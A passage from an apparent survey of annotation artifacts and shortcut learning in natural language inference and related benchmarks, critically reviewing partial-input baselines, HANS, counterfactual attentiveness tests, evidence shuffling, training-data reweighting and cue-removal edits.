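| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, whose writers knew which label they were writing for. On SPR, the network beat the best published result (80.6%) for a system that read both sentences.

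Some of these gains come from artifacts. Each hypothesis in FN+ is its premise with a word replaced by a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues inspected 100 hypotheses that the network had labeled correctly. Only 20% of the 50 not-entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 88% of the 50 entailed ones.

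The gain on SPR comes instead from knowledge about the world, which a person would use too. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient, and the network could predict that "Experts were sentient" was probably true and "The campaign was sentient" false. Poliak and colleagues do not consider relying on this knowledge strictly wrong, although such examples do not test whether a system uses the premise. A high partial-input score is therefore a reason to look for artifacts, but finding out what the baseline learned takes further analysis.

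When language models write a dataset, its labels can be even easier to guess from the hypothesis alone. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the three datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models often reused the same ideas. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs, and 91% of the uses of "pool" are in contradictions. Yet the labels were accurate. In a sample of 300 pairs from each dataset, the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

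### What a weak baseline leaves open

A dataset can contain artifacts even when a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, but a full-input model can get every example right by copying the label from the premise.

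A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so in the other version they encoded the label in a pair of code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis. For example, if the premise contains A, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, neutral when it contains D and contradiction when it contains F. The other code words follow the same scheme. Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence alone reveals the label, but a full-input model can memorise the nine combinations.

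Feng and colleagues looked for such patterns in the real SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", while the model with the extra word correctly answered "contradiction". The training data contain several similar pairs, in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. However, someone who knew that the premises were photo captions might guess that a child facing a camera was smiling.

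A baseline can also fail because nobody trained it on the dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) discusses this problem for questions about images. Asking an existing model the questions without the images shows which ones it can already answer. To find regularities in the test set itself, researchers have to train a model on some of the test questions and test it on the rest. The two methods can give different results. On the benchmark MMMU, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, but a text-only model trained on the test set learned little. GPT-4o's success therefore came from what it had already learned rather than from patterns peculiar to the test.

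The opposite mistake is to take a prompted model's failure on partial input as proof that a dataset has no cues. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,160 NLI examples about Southeast Asian culture, which GPT-5.2 wrote and native speakers checked. The researchers tested two models with 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and a version adapted to Southeast Asian languages. They measured F1, which combines how many examples of each label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. When the models saw only the hypotheses, their F1 scores fell from 77–88% to 21–29%. Because random guessing would score about 33%, the researchers concluded that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

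That conclusion does not follow. Chomphooyod and colleagues ran their models of this type zero-shot (without training them on the task), and they describe no training for the hypothesis-only test. A model that has never seen SEA-NLI's labels could not have learned which phrases go with them. "Neutral" is also a reasonable answer when there is no premise. On a set with equal numbers of each label, a model that always answered "neutral" would have an F1 of 50% for that label and 0% for the other two, or 17% on average. A score below chance may therefore show only that the models often gave the same answer.

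The researchers' check of sentence length suggests that cues remain. A rule that assigned the longest hypotheses to entailment, the shortest to neutral and the rest to contradiction had an F1 of 54% on the harder part of the dataset and only 39% on the rest. They attribute the higher score to a surplus of entailments in the harder part. But the rule did about twice as well there as the prompted models without using the premise. The hypothesis-only result shows that two models could not predict the labels without training. Measuring how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels would require training a classifier on some of them and testing it on the others, much as Proebsting and Poliak did.

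### Full-input models with edited contexts

Gururangan and colleagues found that three full-input models did much better on test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly than on the others. They inferred that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But unlike the hypothesis-only classifier, full-input models also receive the premise and could be using it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compare the models to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to use the giveaways if the relevant context is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when all the information is available.

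They tested RoBERTa-base on SNLI and on a related task, defeasible inference. In that task, a model receives a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the update "He is browsing a menu" makes the hypothesis less likely. On SNLI, the partial-input version of RoBERTa saw only the hypothesis and reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for the full-input version. On defeasible inference, it saw only the update and reached 65%, compared with 82% for the full-input version.

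To test whether the full-input model used the rest of the input, Srikanth and Rudinger looked for test examples that were likely to contain artifacts. They chose examples that either the partial-input model or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases from the full input had labeled correctly. They then edited the context to change the correct label and left the hypothesis or update as it was.

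In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that looks only at the hypothesis must give the same answer to both versions.

One researcher edited 600 examples by hand, half from each task, and the other labeled them without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial. The SNLI half contained 50 examples for each possible change of label, and the full-input model's accuracy on them varied:

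| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On defeasible inference, accuracy was 76% when the edit turned a weakening update into a strengthening one, and 75% for the reverse. The simple word-based classifier was right on only 16% of the edited SNLI examples and 24% of the edited defeasible inference examples, so the edits had not introduced obvious new word cues to the answers.

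The full-input model did not ignore the premise. It gave the new correct label for 73% of the edited SNLI examples, even though the hypotheses had not changed. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for neutral examples edited to entailment. That figure is based on 50 examples, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap from 70%.

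The model got 90% of the contradictions edited to entailment right, so it was not generally reluctant to answer "entailment". Turning a neutral example into an entailment usually requires adding to the premise the detail that the writer had added to the hypothesis. The model may have treated that detail as a sign of "neutral", or these inferences may have been harder for it. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

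The second half of Srikanth and Rudinger's title is too strong. In the text, they write more cautiously that models overcome artifacts "in many, but not all, cases". After some of the edits to defeasible inference examples, the model remained highly confident in its old answer, which they attribute to strong artifacts in the update.

### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Editing contexts by hand is slow, and 600 examples from two related datasets cannot show how much the result varies between tasks. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) introduces an automatic version, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT). They tested models on ten datasets for tasks including NLI, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension.

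CAT replaces the premise with a different one. Deleting the premise would be simpler, but a full-input model was not trained on inputs without one, so any change in its answer could be due to the unfamiliar format.

For NLI, a researcher runs the model on the development set and keeps the examples for which it predicts entailment or contradiction. The researcher then replaces each example's premise with one drawn at random from the same set. In the paper's illustration, "The dog barked" replaces the premise "The other men shuffled", while the hypothesis remains "The other men were shuffled around". The new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label should be neutral. The researcher runs the model on five such replacements per example, and the attentiveness score is the percentage of predictions that differ from the original.

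Other tasks have their own default answer, such as "no answer" for a question about an unrelated passage. The test assumes that the original prediction is wrong for the new pair. Elazar and colleagues checked this by hand on 50 new pairs per dataset. It held for all 50 pairs in each of the three NLI datasets and for at least 92% of the pairs in every other dataset.

They compared the attentiveness scores with the performance of partial-input baselines trained on the same datasets. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with two labels, the partial-input baseline beat the majority baseline by at most 10.5 points, and the full-input models had attentiveness scores from 97.0% to 100%. On MNLI, the best hypothesis-only model reached 61.7%, against 35.4% for the majority baseline, and the full-input models' attentiveness ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. The least attentive model kept its answer for more than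 half of the pairs after an unrelated premise replaced the original.

The reading comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 is an exception to the apparent link between strong baselines and inattentive models. A baseline that saw only the questions scored up to 98.5%, but the full-input models' attentiveness was between 97.6% and 99.5%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a weak baseline usually went with attentive models, whereas a strong one did not predict whether models relied on part of the input.

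On MNLI, the larger version was less attentive than the smaller one in five of the six fine-tuned model families. DeBERTa's attentiveness, for example, was 78.8% for the base version and 68.6% for the large one.

GPT-3 became less attentive to MNLI premises as its prompt included more demonstrations (worked examples), even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved. Its attentiveness was 92.9% with no demonstrations, 66.0% with one per label and 62.0% with three per label. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI during training, which would help it with the original pairs but not the new ones. That does not explain why it was so attentive without demonstrations. One version of Flan-T5 showed almost no drop, scoring 98.9% without demonstrations and 98.6% with one per label.

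All of these models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models treat a premise. The comparison between datasets is more useful today, because it shows that the same kind of model can pass on one dataset and fail on another.

A high CAT score is also limited evidence that a model uses the premise properly. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis share many words would score very well, since a random premise seldom shares many words with the hypothesis. It would fail on HANS, the test set built to expose that shortcut. CAT also leaves out every example for which the model originally predicts "neutral", so a model could ignore the premise in those cases without affecting its score.

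The test does not suit every dataset. Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI because "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of the 50 random pairs they checked. Many of SNLI's captions mention a man, a woman or a child, and annotators usually assume that two captions with a similar subject describe the same person. If the premise describes a man pointing at a chalkboard and the hypothesis describes a person hiking over rough ground, annotators may label the pair a contradiction instead of "neutral", as the test requires for unrelated sentences.

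### Pairing a baseline with an evidence shuffle

Shao (2026) proposes reporting a partial-input score and a replacement test together, in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*. The proposal concerns benchmarks in which a system answers a question or checks a claim with the help of some evidence. It is aimed especially at weakly labeled benchmarks, whose makers generate labels by rules instead of asking people. The two scores are:

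MPDS = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system

ΔEvi = accuracy of the full system − its accuracy with shuffled evidence

Metadata are simple properties of an item, such as question type or answer form. The metadata predictor always picks the most common label for those properties. To shuffle the evidence, a researcher gives each item the evidence from another item and keeps the question and label the same. If ΔEvi is zero, the system does as well with the wrong evidence as with the right evidence.

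An artificial version of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA shows that a metadata score (MPDS) can miss when a system does not depend on having the right evidence. ΔEvi was zero, so the system had no such dependence. Its MPDS was 0.643, meaning that metadata alone achieved less than two thirds of the full system's accuracy. That score on its own could suggest that the evidence accounted for the rest. Shao constructed this case deliberately and found no existing benchmark with the same combination, so the example does not show that the metadata score misses the problem in practice.

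ΔEvi can be misleading too, because it depends on the model. On SNLI, with the premise as the evidence, ΔEvi was −0.010 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and between 0.26 and 0.37 for four small language models. The classifier's result suggests that the premise does not matter, but the classifier probably could not use the premise, because it adds up a weight for each word and cannot relate words in the premise to words in the hypothesis. Each SNLI premise normally appears with all three labels, so its words reveal little about the label without the hypothesis.

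One of the four models, SciBERT, scored 59.8% given only the hypotheses and 33.7% given only the premises. So SNLI has a strong partial-input baseline, but models trained on it also use the premise.

The size of ΔEvi is hard to interpret. A hypothetical model that got 90% of SNLI right and answered "neutral" to every shuffled pair would drop to about 33%, for a ΔEvi of 0.57. The four real models had a much lower ΔEvi, perhaps because they partly relied on the hypothesis. But even a model that understood both sentences perfectly would still get some answers right after the shuffle, since a hypothesis such as "There are people outdoors" is true of many photos.

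A near-zero ΔEvi can also result from lopsided labels. Shao rebuilt HotpotQA from real questions, and ΔEvi was at most 0.002 with three language models. However, 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a model could score 96% by always giving that label. Shao treats this result as a warning, not as proof that the evidence is irrelevant.

FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, served as a positive control. ΔEvi was 0.13 with the simple classifier and between 0.63 and 0.68 with the language models. After the shuffle, one of the models gave no verdict on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, so the change in evidence certainly affected its output.

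A model that correctly answers "not enough information" may have detected only that the evidence was about something else. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models to check scientific claims and varied the evidence in the examples labeled "not enough information". Models trained with unrelated passages in these examples did almost perfectly on new claims with unrelated passages. But on 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was relevant but did not settle the claim, they labeled only 22% correctly and wrongly judged 57% of the claims to be supported. Models trained with passages that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it labeled 69% of the same cases correctly.

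The random replacements in both CAT and Shao's shuffle resemble the unrelated passages. A model that passes such a test has used the premise or evidence at least enough to detect a change of topic. The test does not show that the model can judge what relevant evidence implies.

### The same cue in trained and prompted models

Whether a model has trained on a dataset's labels matters a great deal, as a recent case shows. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a language model judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed task and has to identify the step that caused the failure. One set contains 311 runs of an agent in a text game, each with 30 steps and one error that the benchmark's makers introduced deliberately.

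A judge often has to compare steps to recognise an error properly. In one run, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. Yet a simple classifier that scored each step without seeing the others identified the faulty step in all 311 runs. In 310 of the runs, the faulty step could also be found by checking where the agent's reasoning stopped. The way the makers had introduced the errors left reasoning in the log up to that step and none afterwards.

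GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did not use this. Without training on the benchmark, they found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, so the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

They also trained two smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark's labels. These scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original logs. Adding the reasoning lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 98 to 99 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 31 to 36. Before training, it had lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points, so the text was not confusing enough to explain these drops.

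At most 8.4% of the trained models' answers moved to the new end of the reasoning, although every answer that became wrong named a step after the error. A test that counted only answers that followed the cue to its new position would have missed most of the reliance on the cue, which showed up in the loss of accuracy.

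## Do models use the surface artifacts in their training data?

The language model judges in the last section used a cue after training on it, but the full-input models mostly followed the premise when it conflicted with a cue. To find out when models rely on artifacts, researchers first tested them on inputs where a known cue points to the wrong answer. Later studies changed the training data or removed the cue from individual inputs.

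### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, a test set that exposes reliance on word overlap, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned three rules. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it.

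MNLI's training data favored these rules. The lexical overlap rule gave the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for 261. Those 261 exceptions may have done little to stop models from learning the rule, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut based on negation.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. BERT got 84% of MNLI's test set right, but its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the rule worked:

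| Rule | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

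People also found HANS difficult. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but they scored about the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the rules. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar grammar may explain some of BERT's errors, but it can hardly explain why BERT got 0% on pairs as simple as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". But BERT did not apply the overlap rule everywhere. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor".

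The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training without some types of sentence and tested BERT on those. It correctly rejected 98% of inferences such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" to "The lawyer saw the banker", up from 22%. But its accuracy on passive sentences that did entail the hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, treating any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

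The training data do not fully determine which rule a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

### Single words as inputs

HANS tests rules that researchers thought of in advance. Gardner and colleagues instead tested whether models had picked up the many weak correlations that their z-statistic detects. They used a RoBERTa model trained on RTE and an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest.

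Gardner and colleagues gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label. In ALBERT, trained on SNLI, this average was higher for high-z words than for low-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In RoBERTa, trained on RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think this is because RTE is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, but the two models also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the data and how much to the model.

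They chose such unnatural inputs because swapping words within real sentences would have turned most of those sentences into nonsense. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in context. The result shows that ALBERT had learned associations between words and labels, but a premise and a full hypothesis might easily outweigh an effect of about 10 points.

### Reweighting the training data

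Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested models on ordinary sentences. A model that relies on "nobody" as a sign of contradiction should do better on test examples where the word appears with its usual label than on those where it doesn't. For each label, the researchers took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics, leaving out very common words such as "the". They divided the test examples containing these words into a usual-label set and an unusual-label set. An example could be in both sets if it contained several of the words.

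A permutation test gives the probability that, if the model's correct answers were spread randomly over both sets, the usual-label set would contain at least as many of them as it actually does. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large three times on each of three datasets: SNLI, QQP (deciding whether two questions are duplicates) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). The probability was below 10⁻¹⁶ for every model trained on SNLI or QQP. For the QNLI models it was between 0.006 and 0.053, which is much weaker evidence.

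To test whether the training data had caused this bias, Serrano and colleagues gave each training example a weight that set how much the model learned from it. They chose the weights to make the labels as balanced as possible for every word that occurred at least 100 times (3,866 words in SNLI).

The word "nobody" shows how hard this is. It occurs in 2,368 contradictions in SNLI's training data and in only 13 other examples. To reduce the share of contradictions to a third, those 13 would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, even before accounting for any other word.

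The method made the labels more even for single words in all three datasets, although it failed on MNLI, which had the least bias to begin with. But in a random sample of 200 pairs of adjacent words from each dataset, the labels became less even. The table gives the average distance between a label's share among examples containing a word or pair and the share expected without an artifact:

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
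|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP still favoured the usual labels (p ≤ 0.000012). Pretraining, the earlier training on general text, could have caused this bias, so the researchers also trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, from scratch on the reweighted data alone. The LSTMs showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets, so the bias does not require pretraining.

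Serrano and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may have learned the old associations through word pairs. They may also have learned less from the unusual examples because there were so few. Giving 13 sentences a higher weight doesn't make them more varied. The HANS experiment fits this second explanation, because BERT stopped following the rule when the researchers added thousands of new exceptions.

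Some unusual examples may also be of poor quality. SNLI's premises describe photos, which seldom show what someone's favorite thing is, so a hypothesis with "favorite" should usually be neutral. A gold label other than neutral is therefore more likely to be wrong. Such examples are a problem for the test as well as for training, because a model that relied on no single word would still score lower on the unusual-label set if its examples were harder or more often mislabeled. The probabilities, like the z-statistic, also measure how strong the evidence of a difference is rather than how large the difference is, so they do not show how much of the bias the reweighting removed.

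### Removing a cue with UNMASK

Counterfactual edits are a more direct test. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava used them on the ten MNLI patterns that remained from the 625 GPT-4o had proposed. The screen on examples where the cue and the gold label disagree eliminated none of the ten for either BERT or RoBERTa.

For each pattern, GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove it without changing the correct label. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 accepted NLI edits had kept their label and that the other five were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

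The researchers measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the label that usually goes with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if the average drop was more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. BERT used nine patterns and RoBERTa six:

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average drop for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
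| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
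| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
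| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance. The evidence is weak, because BERT's average drop was larger for this pattern than for two of the patterns it was judged to use. This pattern failed the test (p = 0.113) because it had only 27 pairs, while those two had 75 and 78. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass. The researchers calculate that their test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the result leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern.

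The evidence for a difference between the two models is stronger. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's average drop was under 3 points with every random seed. In one run, the pattern with "there" or "is" in the premise had almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91), although the same 78 edits clearly affected BERT.

The size of a drop is harder to interpret. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all, so part of the drop for one pattern may be due to removing the others. Any rewriting may also make a model less confident, even if the cue stays in place.

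Other edits may make a model's reliance on an artifact look lower than it is. In one example, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis is that "neither" may do so because "no one knows this construction style", and the edited version is that they "cannot" because the style "is unknown". The program no longer detects a negation, because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". Yet a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction could still rely on "cannot".

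### The zero result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. The filter found ten patterns in each, all lists of words such as "brilliant" or "awful". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDb had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of them by the researchers' criteria. The average change in probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDb.

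The researchers expected this because they consider such words relevant to the task, and they conclude that the test correctly distinguishes these words from shortcuts. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the result would probably be near zero whatever rule the model followed.

A model that ignores grammar and just counts positive and negative words would pass this test. Suppose a long review calls a film brilliant, moving, funny and beautifully shot. GPT-4o removes "brilliant" but has to keep the review positive, so it leaves the other praise in place and perhaps adds some of its own. The model still counts several positive words and no negative ones, so its prediction hardly changes. IMDb reviews average 231 words or word fragments, which leaves plenty of room for other praise or criticism. SST-2's sentences are much shorter, but an edited sentence still has to express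 the same opinion. The zero result shows that BERT did not depend on the removed words once the rest of the review conveyed the same sentiment, but not that BERT understood the reviews.

Results on a third dataset, CivilComments, also cast doubt on the researchers' explanation. The task is to recognise toxic online comments, and both models used all ten patterns. Removing one of them, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. Insults express toxicity as directly as "awful" expresses a bad opinion of a film, so if a cue's relevance to the task explained the zero on sentiment, removing the insults should have had little effect too.

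Most of the other patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which do not make a comment toxic. RoBERTa was no better than BERT at ignoring these mentions. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into 16 groups, by label and by which of eight identities they mentioned. RoBERTa scored 55.7% on its worst group, compared with 59.0% for BERT. RoBERTa had done far better than BERT on HANS (74.5% to 52.4%). A model that avoids the shortcuts in one dataset may therefore still use those in another.

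### An artifact with no detected effect

In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) looked for an artifact in GooseReason-0.7M, a training dataset for reasoning models with 700,000 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, code and science. For each question, the dataset's makers removed a passage from a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. The correct option is always the original passage, so if its style differs from that of the replacements, a model could learn to pick it without reasoning.

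Xin first trained a classifier to distinguish originals from replacements by five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen original above a randomly chosen replacement, was 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was about 0.58 for mathematics and science but only 0.416 for code. Xin inspected ten code questions and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" to ">". This explains why the classifier couldn't tell originals from replacements, but not why it did so much worse than chance, since identical statistics should give an AUROC near 0.5.

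Xin then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, rewarding them for choosing the right letter. One copy trained on the original questions, and the other on a control version in which another model had paraphrased every option, or restyled it if it was code, to remove the difference in style.

Both copies then answered 900 new questions in several versions. In the neutralised version, all the options were paraphrased. The adversarial version was the same except that one wrong option had its original wording. Xin expected a model that used the artifact to be drawn to this option, and defined the exploitation gap as accuracy on the neutralised version minus accuracy on the adversarial one:

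| Training data | Original questions | Neutralised | Adversarial | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased control | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The gap was no larger for the model trained on the original data, so Xin concludes that the model did not use the artifact. But the difference between the gaps is about five questions out of 900. Xin trained each model only once, for 60 steps, and acknowledges that longer training might give a different result.

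The low accuracy is a more serious problem, because models that have barely learned to answer the questions can't show much about which cues they would use if they had. With four options, guessing would score 0.25, and both models scored lower than that on the neutralised and adversarial questions. In mathematics they scored between 0.10 and 0.17 on every version.

The adversarial version may also test for the wrong behaviour. In the original training data, the correct option was human text, and text by the generating model was always wrong. The wrong option that Xin restored was written by the generating model, so a model that had learned to recognise this style should avoid it, which would make its exploitation gap smaller or even negative. A better test would give a wrong option the style of human text. The experiment shows that the surface statistics carry a weak signal, but it provides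 little evidence about whether training on these data leads a model to use that signal.

### Does more imbalance mean more reliance?

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a model does not always rely on a cue more when the cue agrees with the label more often in training. They trained very small transformers, the type of neural network that most language models use, to tell whether the sum of a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even.

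The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on 2,048 sequences where it was always wrong. They counted a training run as successful if the model got all of these right at any check during training. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded for models with one layer and one attention head (a component that selects which parts of the input to use), and for models with two layers of two heads each:

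| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

More imbalance kept the smaller models relying on the shortcut but helped the larger ones learn the real rule. Chou and Hoang propose an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts a model's parameters. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it is confident and right on most examples, so these produce small gradients, while the exceptions still produce large ones.

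A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the shortcut is right 90% of the time, and a model that has learned only the shortcut gives its answer a probability of 0.9. With the standard loss, the gradient on the model's output is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct label. This is 0.1 when the shortcut is right and 0.9 for an exception, so the average exception produces a gradient nine times as large. In general, if the shortcut is right with probability r, the ratio is r / (1 − r). Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.8 in the one-layer models and 16.8 in the two-layer ones. They suggest, on correlational evidence, that a second layer lets the model learn the real rule alongside the shortcut, whereas in one layer the two compete for the same parameters.

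The rise from 0% to 77% overstates the experiment's evidence of reliance on the shortcut. When the shortcut is right half the time, it carries no information, and the two-layer models did not develop a strong version of it. They failed to learn the task, which is different from relying on the shortcut. The increase from 43% to 77% is more relevant because the shortcut was useful in both conditions.

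The answer can also depend on when in training a model is tested. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the two-layer models learned it first and got almost every exception wrong. The models that went on to learn the real rule took anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data to do so. Testing them earlier would have shown almost complete reliance on the shortcut.

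A second layer did not help on every task. When the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the shortcut used the largest number's remainder, the best one-layer models succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer models in 27%. The training data also contained many exceptions to the shortcut, about 1,600 out of 16,384 examples even at the highest imbalance, whereas the word "nobody" in SNLI has 13 exceptions.

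## How do counterfactual edits test a single prediction?

Ravuru and Srivastava edited cues out of many examples and averaged the results to decide whether a model relied on each cue. Each result compares the model's predictions for one example before and after an edit. A single comparison can show whether one prediction depended on the cue, provided the edit changed nothing else that matters.

### The effect of an edit

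For one example, the effect of an edit on a label is the change in the probability that the model gives to that label:

effect = p(label | edited input) − p(label | original input)

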